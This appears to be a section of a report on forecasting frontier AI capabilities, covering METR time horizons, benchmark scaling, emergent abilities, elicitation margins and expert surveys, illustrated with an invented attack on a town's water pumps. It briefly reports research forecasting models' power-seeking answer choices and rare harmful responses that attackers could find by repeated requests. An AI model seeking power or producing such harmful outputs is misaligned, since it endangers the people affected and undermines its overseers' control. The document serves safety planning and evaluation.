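METR's interval for the middle estimate ran from 107 to 161 days, which by itself allows anything from 27 to 65 hours. A fit to recent models picks up a change of pace sooner, but it rests on few data points. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January update, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement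 learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budgets.

### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set this a little above the long-run trend in case progress had sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40 hours.

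Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra gave little weight to the 12-hour estimate because the interval was so wide, but was more persuaded by the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once. Cotra no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. The new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

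That same month METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Four months after Opus 4.5, a 7-month doubling time would have given a horizon of 7.4 hours, which is below the interval, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have given 10.8 hours, which is within it.

In November 2026 METR published results from an extended set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Going from 5 hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, which would be complete in October 2026 at 3.6 months each, or in August 2027 at 7 months each. The recent trend gave a much more accurate forecast,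 and the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

A working week is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well short of the 100 hours in the revised forecast. The comparison is rough because the year is not over, METR has changed its tasks, and there may be stronger models than GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Still, Cotra seems to have relied too heavily first on the long-run average and then, perhaps, on one impressive model.

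Forecasters have also erred by expecting a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours, so progress was faster than the historical trend but much slower than those arguments suggested.

### Combining many benchmarks

Because METR's tasks are mostly about software, forecasters also use composite indices that draw on many kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number *a* for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

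s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

All these numbers are estimated together from the published scores. A model tested only on an old benchmark can be compared with one tested only on a new benchmark if enough other models were tested on both. The index can therefore continue after any single benchmark becomes too easy.

The units of such a scale are partly a matter of convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores usually show which model is better but not by how much, since a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. If so, the shape of a composite index's trend line cannot prove that ability is growing steadily or that progress has accelerated. The index can still be useful for forecasting if its past values reliably predict something people care about, such as success at a particular kind of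 attack.

The link between benchmark scores and performance on real work has to be tested. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose a benchmark's top score rises from 50% to 73% in six months. A forecaster who extends the line in percentage points will predict 96% after another six months and an impossible 119% six months later. Forecasters usually avoid this by converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before fitting the line. In log-odds, the score rises from about 0 to 1. Extending that line gives 2 and 3 for the next two six-month periods, which convert back to 88% and 95%.

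Log-odds also give proper weight to progress near the top of a benchmark. Raising a score from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while raising it from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Both gains are five percentage points, but the second is nearly four times as large in log-odds.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gain on MMLU went with a gain on MMLU-Pro that was almost the same size in log-odds (a slope of 0.98), but larger in percentage points (1.31) and on a plain logarithmic scale (1.98). A forecaster who joins the two tests into one long trend will get different growth rates depending on the scale. Log-odds are a natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but Costa notes that this alone does not make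 them the correct one. They also assume that a perfect score is possible, which is false if some of a benchmark's questions are faulty.

### A forecast whose date has passed

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how AI agents would perform at the beginning of 2026. They first tested how well six forecasting methods would have predicted the known results of 38 existing models. For the forecast itself, they extended the trend in models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

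One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent has to fix. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of these problems and that general-purpose agents with little elicitation would solve 54%.

By August 2025 the top score was about 75%, according to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread. In November Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still the best published result at the end of the year. The same model solved about 74% with a minimal agent that could only type commands. The forecasts were 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple ones.

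Six points is a respectable error for a forecast made almost a year ahead, though it looks worse as a failure rate, because the best agent failed at 19% of the problems instead of 13%. The larger mistake was about elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agent to score 33 points higher than a simple one, and the gap was about 7. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, but it proved too conservative only for the simple agents. A safety team that had planned for the 54% forecast for simple agents, on the grounds that most attackers lack skill at elicitation, would have been badly surprised.

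### When the tasks run out

The reliability of a time-horizon estimate depends on the tasks near that length. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and none over 30 hours. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate of that point is largely a guess. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The extended November set restores some ability to measure long horizons, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes measurement as increasingly difficult.

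Human times are also least certain for long tasks, where they matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

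These errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

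A more basic problem is that time horizons may mean less for very long tasks, because these can be divided into shorter ones. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can split a project that would take one person many months into parts that take days or weeks. If agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably and split up projects well, they might be able to make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would mean little more than one of 100. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a project so cleanly is itself a long and difficult task. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, a month of one person's work that a team could finish in a few days would count as a few days.

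### How much the modelling choices matter

METR's March analysis followed the discovery of a mistake in its fitting procedure. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other defensible choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the task set.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR counted Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because those failures had made the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80%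 horizons rose by up to 100%.

A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Removing the tasks with public solutions lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had scored highly on a handful of machine-learning problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. METR regards task selection as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction, and most other choices give results within that range.

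Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions whether equal ratios of human time are equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's January figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may therefore come from the choice of scale. That choice would not explain the growth since then, which took place at horizons where difficulty rises steadily with human time.

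### What the public record is missing

Costa examined whether the published data can support forecasts like these, using evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa compiled benchmark results, training inputs and later corrections for 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies with closed models mostly keep their compute secret, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no estimate. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon in the METR data that Costa used, although METR had measured a few open-weight models on its earlier task set, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

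The chart currently has too little data for planners to estimate the diffusion delay, which is the number of months that pass before open-weight models reach a given time horizon.

Changes to the tests also create a break in the trend. METR's January 2026 version lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Costa compared the seven models with results on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. Seven models are too few to measure the difference well, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31. It is safest not to join old and new results into one trend line unless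 enough models have taken both tests.

METR produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's sample (73%). These measurements share tasks and methods, so a flaw in either would affect them all. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made much of the audit possible, and doesn't reject forecasting. Costa proposes that forecasters state which version of a test they are predicting, how the model will be run and how much computing power it may use, and that they check their methods against past data after every change to the test.

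### Work that is hard to check

METR needs tasks that a program can score, and companies can most easily train their models on the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check success instantly, such as by running tests on code. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may be unclear for months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

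METR's November 2026 update tested this directly by adding tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

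In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a critic of the trend, compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. He found that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One reconstruction put the leading model's horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

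The comparison probably exaggerates how wrong METR's measurements are. Naam's long horizons come from converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, which adds error, and METR never said its tasks represented ordinary work. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible or too vague to complete, and if more than a fifth are, no agent can reach 80% success even on short tasks. Naam discusses these objections and still thinks the forecasts are far too high. The internal data are good evidence against treating a 40-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. They are less informative about an attacker who can choose a well-defined target and see immediately whether an attack has worked.

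### Using a general trend to prepare for one danger

To estimate when AI will gain a specific dangerous capability, a planner can take the growth rate from the general trend but needs tests in the relevant field to set the starting level. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, though at very different levels, and expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

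In the invented case of the town's water pumps, suppose that breaking into the replica plant takes a human expert 160 hours, and that the best agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on similar attacks. The agent's horizon must double three times to reach 160 hours, which would take 11 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one. If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the range widens to 7 to 28 months.

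This forecast is very imprecise, but it is enough for some decisions. Replacing the pump controllers takes 36 months, and open-weight models follow 6 months after the first capable system. Even with 28 months of warning before that first system, the new controllers would arrive 2 months late, so the utility should start now whichever growth rate is right. The AI company's filter takes 6 months to build, so it will be ready even if the first capable system is only 7 months away, provided work starts promptly. The law takes 24 months, and it is the only measure for which the growth rate determines whether it arrives in time. It would come 11 months late in the fastest case and with time to spare in the slowest, so a better forecast would be worth funding for that decision.

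The planner also has to choose the right success rate. A hospital that relies on an AI system needs it to work nearly every time, while an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught needs only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 88% of the time. With β equal to 1, the task length at which an agent succeeds 10% of the time is nine times its 50% horizon, or 180 hours in this example, so a patient attacker could already manage the 160-hour break-in. However, attempts are rarely independent. GPT-5 failed every time at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and trying again does not help with a task that an agent cannot do. Testers can measure how much repeated attempts help by running the attack many times on the replica and reporting how often a set of 20 attempts includes at least one success.

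Planners can also rehearse for abilities that models don't have yet, without having to predict correctly when those abilities will arrive. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research that simulated working with models capable of 200-hour tasks.

The general trend deserves more weight for some dangers than for others. It is fairly close evidence about hacking, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and software attacks often give quick, clear feedback. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can help someone grow a virus, where an experiment may take weeks and fail for reasons nobody can see. For that danger, rapid progress in software is a reason to run laboratory studies with novices sooner and more often, but it cannot be used to predict when AI will be able to help.

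## Predicting larger models from experiments on smaller ones

AI developers can estimate how a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. They train several small models in the same way and measure how performance improves with size. This method predicts a model's average error well, but predicting what the model will be able to do has been much harder.

### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The model's loss measures its error. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss tends to fall smoothly as the compute used in training grows, and a scaling law describes the fall:

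L(C) = aC^(−b) + c.

Here *C* is the training compute and *c* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. Its size depends on *a*, and *b* determines how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26. The law fits these losses with a = 2, b = 0.1 and c = 1, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about a fifth. For a run with 10,000 units, it predicts a loss of 2 × 10,000^(−0.1) + 1, or about 1.80.

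Small runs are a poor guide to the irreducible loss. A second curve, with a = 2.5, b = 0.076 and c = 0.5, fits the same three results to within 0.01. It predicts 1.74 for the run with 10,000 units, which is still close, but at 100 million units it gives 1.12, while the first curve gives 1.32. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with real models. Laws fitted to separate samples of small runs agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

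They also found that many researchers see no scaling law in small models because they try too few combinations of training settings. These settings, which developers choose before training, include the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations tried at each model size, no usable law appeared. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models were also harder to tune. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

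### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any results from it, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

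OpenAI also forecast a more practical measure, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

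The method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, because pass rates of zero give no trend to extrapolate. A trend can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse at this, but GPT-4 did better, and OpenAI gave it as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The report has no advance forecast for professional exams either. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

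### From loss to abilities

Loss helps forecasters predict particular abilities only if those abilities change with it in a regular way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). In the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. The experimental set-up also affected the results. On a test of common sense, one research team's models improved steadily as loss fell, while the performance of a second team's models rose and fell, although both teams had trained on the same body of text. The second team had used fewer answer choices, among other differences.

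Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. An engineer can therefore choose the better of two designs by comparing their losses, without knowing what either model will be able to do. But a safety planner needs to predict those abilities, and loss is a less reliable guide to them across generations because developers change their training data.

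Better statistical methods can reduce prediction error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's future accuracy on a task from its accuracy so far and its errors on individual tokens. The predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the error on the task that matters can still be large, and the method probably can't help much with predicting accuracy on a task at which every model so far has failed.

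### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. One of its examples is arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until about 10²³ operations.

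A smaller model's failure can also mislead researchers about what larger models will be able to do. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

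Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from harsh scoring. If a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
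| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

Accuracy per step rises evenly, but most of the gain in whole-task success comes at the end. Small tests exaggerate this effect. At an accuracy of 0.80 per step, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 56% chance of seeing no successes and may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the strict scoring. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable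 abilities.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve on some of their tasks while scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict where the scores would start to rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on some tasks improves only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

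Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do a task well and a group that could not. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump in performance only because the larger model happened to be in the better group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps to when a model learns which earlier words to attend to, and notes that success becomes more likely as models grow. Small experiments can then estimate the probability that a large model will have the ability, but a company that trains only one large model will still have to test it to find out.

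Both sides of the dispute leave a problem for anyone who has to prepare. If the break-in in the invented case of the town's water pumps takes 20 steps, an attacker must complete all of them to harm the utility. The chance of a successful attack can therefore rise from 1% to 36% within one or two model generations, even if the model improves smoothly at each step. Smooth progress gives a warning only if testers measure it, by scoring each step separately and running enough attempts to detect a 1% success rate. They also have to know the steps, which they can list for a known kind of attack but not for one that nobody has thought of. And if the ability depends on something the model either learns or doesn't, the scores for individual steps may give no warning.

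### Fine-tuning as a preview

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can enable a model to do that task when it would otherwise fail. Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this effect in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) to predict when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning.

They describe a model's score on a task as flat until its training loss L falls to a level E, and rising in a straight line after that:

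score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which a model starts to succeed. Fine-tuning moves E towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to show how E depends on the amount. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

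The researchers fitted the method to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks. The researchers then removed the strongest small models to see how early the method would have worked. For general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), it needed only models trained with up to about a quarter of the compute of the first model to succeed at the task. For common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with up to about half.

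Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a forecast across a factor of 4 in compute gives 10 to 12 months of warning, and one across a factor of 2 gives only 5 or 6. Better algorithms would shorten both. In the water-pump case, the longer warning leaves enough time to build the AI company's filter, which takes 6 months, but not to pass the law, which takes 24. OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a factor of 1,000, but only for problems that small models could already solve occasionally.

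Snell and colleagues also tested the method on a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, where Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems. The method predicted that a model of the same family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion. They warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents that have to combine many skills, and most of the hacking that worries planners requires agents to do this.

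A successful preview of a dangerous ability is also evidence of a current risk. If a few hundred examples are enough to teach a small open-weight model the task, an attacker who has those examples doesn't need to wait for a larger model.

### Forecasting during a training run

A developer can also watch for signs of a coming ability during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for a simple ability called induction. If "Anna Smith" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later, the model should predict "Smith". Before it can do this, a part of the network called a previous-token head has to learn to look back at the previous token. Researchers can measure this head directly.

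Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, varying only the random starting point. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head formed about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction. A forecast based on training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

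The test was unusually strict because Howe fixed and published the forecasting rule before training the new models. The rule gives a 300-step window in which induction should appear. It was right for 10 out of 10 models with a wider network and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. Howe also trained models that could never acquire induction, for example because their training text contained no repetition, and the rule never predicted induction for them.

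Howe then built a language designed to make the rule fail, in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. The rule gave a false alarm on all 10 models that could not learn induction. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the amount of data per step lengthened the gap between the warning sign and induction by a factor of about 2.3, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps no longer worked. A proportional rule, which predicted induction at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appeared, was right for all 5 models in a third blind test.

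Howe lists several obstacles to applying these results to the largest models. Researchers know of no comparable warning sign for most of the abilities that worry them. A company trains one large model at a time and has no versions that lack the ability, so it can't measure how often the warning sign would give a false alarm. Any change to the training method may require recalibration, and nobody knows why the ratio is 1.19 or whether it holds for other abilities. Howe's experiments also covered only one ability, in very small models.

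Even if the method carried over, the warning would be short. If a dangerous ability appeared on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would come around day 50. Ten days are enough to schedule extra tests or tighten security around the model's files, but most mitigations take far longer to build.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model can pass every test before release and still do something dangerous once millions of people use it, because testers try thousands of requests while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from a small test. For each request, they measure the probability of a harmful response, even if it is tiny. They then use extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

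If *p* is the highest probability among *n* requests, the method assumes that −log₁₀ *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Then −log₁₀ *p* has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. It should be about 2.7 among 10,000 requests and about 1.8 among 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. An attacker who found that last request and repeated it 100 times would probably get the harmful response at least once. In practice, the researchers fit this relationship to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

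The researchers tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A simpler method based on the typical request, rather than the riskiest ones, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. In a separate experiment, the method also accurately forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers under various instructions from the company deploying it.

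Even with an error as large as a factor of 10, a developer can use the forecast to decide whether to strengthen a filter before release. The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues assume future requests will resemble those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The largest forecasts also covered only about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, while a popular model may receive a million times as many.

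### Elicitation as a preview of the next model

The cheapest way to estimate what the next model will be able to do is to test the current one with better tools, more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while working on a task) or further training. If the current model then succeeds at a task it used to fail, an ordinary user may soon be able to do the same task with its successor. And as costs fall, what only a large organisation can afford to do with a model today shows what many others will be able to do later.

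Most tests aren't designed for prediction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, wrote in a 2025 call for proposals that evaluations are closer to snapshots of present performance than predictions of future performance. It wanted researchers to measure how much each kind of improvement adds to performance and determine which ones should lead a company to retest a released model.

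The AI Security Institute has since measured one of them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual to work with and let them submit repeated answers. The gains differed widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
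| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain because they varied greatly between models and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The usual limits in software were already generous, so the small gains there don't show that extra compute is useless. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that high limit was too low to measure their full ability.

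Newer models generally made better use of large compute budgets, so a test with a fixed, small budget may underestimate each new model by more than the last. But extra compute can't always make an old model perform as well as a new one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, and on a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the oldest of five models also levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An old model's failure with a huge budget is therefore weak evidence that its successor will fail.

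Better tools can matter as much as more compute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of the software that turns a model into an agent, cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The gap for the later Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned earlier, was only about 7 points. This is partly because its scores were closer to 100%, but the gap also shrank by about two thirds in log-odds. Newer models seem to need less help with this kind of task.

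Companies allow for such gaps with a safety margin. They act when a model's test results come close to a capability threshold, because better elicitation might bring the model up to it. The gaps just described show how much this margin can vary. In the water-pump case, the AI company has promised a filter if its model succeeds in 3 out of 10 attacks on the replica plant. Strong elicitation multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by about 3.3. If the same factor applied here, a model that succeeds 11% of the time in a basic test could reach 30% with better tools, so the company should act at 11%. With the factor of 1.5 measured for Claude Opus 4.5, it could wait until 22%.

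A test with few attempts can also miss an ability. A model with an 11% success rate fails all of 10 independent attempts about 30% of the time. A wide margin reduces this risk, but it may delay a useful product or require safeguards against an ability the model never acquires. A company can keep the margin narrower if it tests often, because the margin then only has to cover the improvements expected before the next test. This doesn't work for an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall the weights after a bad result, so the margin has to cover every improvement in tools and training that anyone may later apply to them.

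## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers use surveys and forecasting tournaments for questions they can't answer from a trend line or a small model, such as how much more likely an epidemic becomes once AI can coach amateurs in virology, or in which decade a machine will settle a famous conjecture. Surveys collect the opinions of many specialists, and tournaments also score the answers once the outcomes are known. By late 2026, enough outcomes were known to judge several panels, and most of them had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

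### What AI researchers expected

The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered them payment. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, because mentioning danger might have attracted mainly people who were already worried. About 15% took part.

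*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060.

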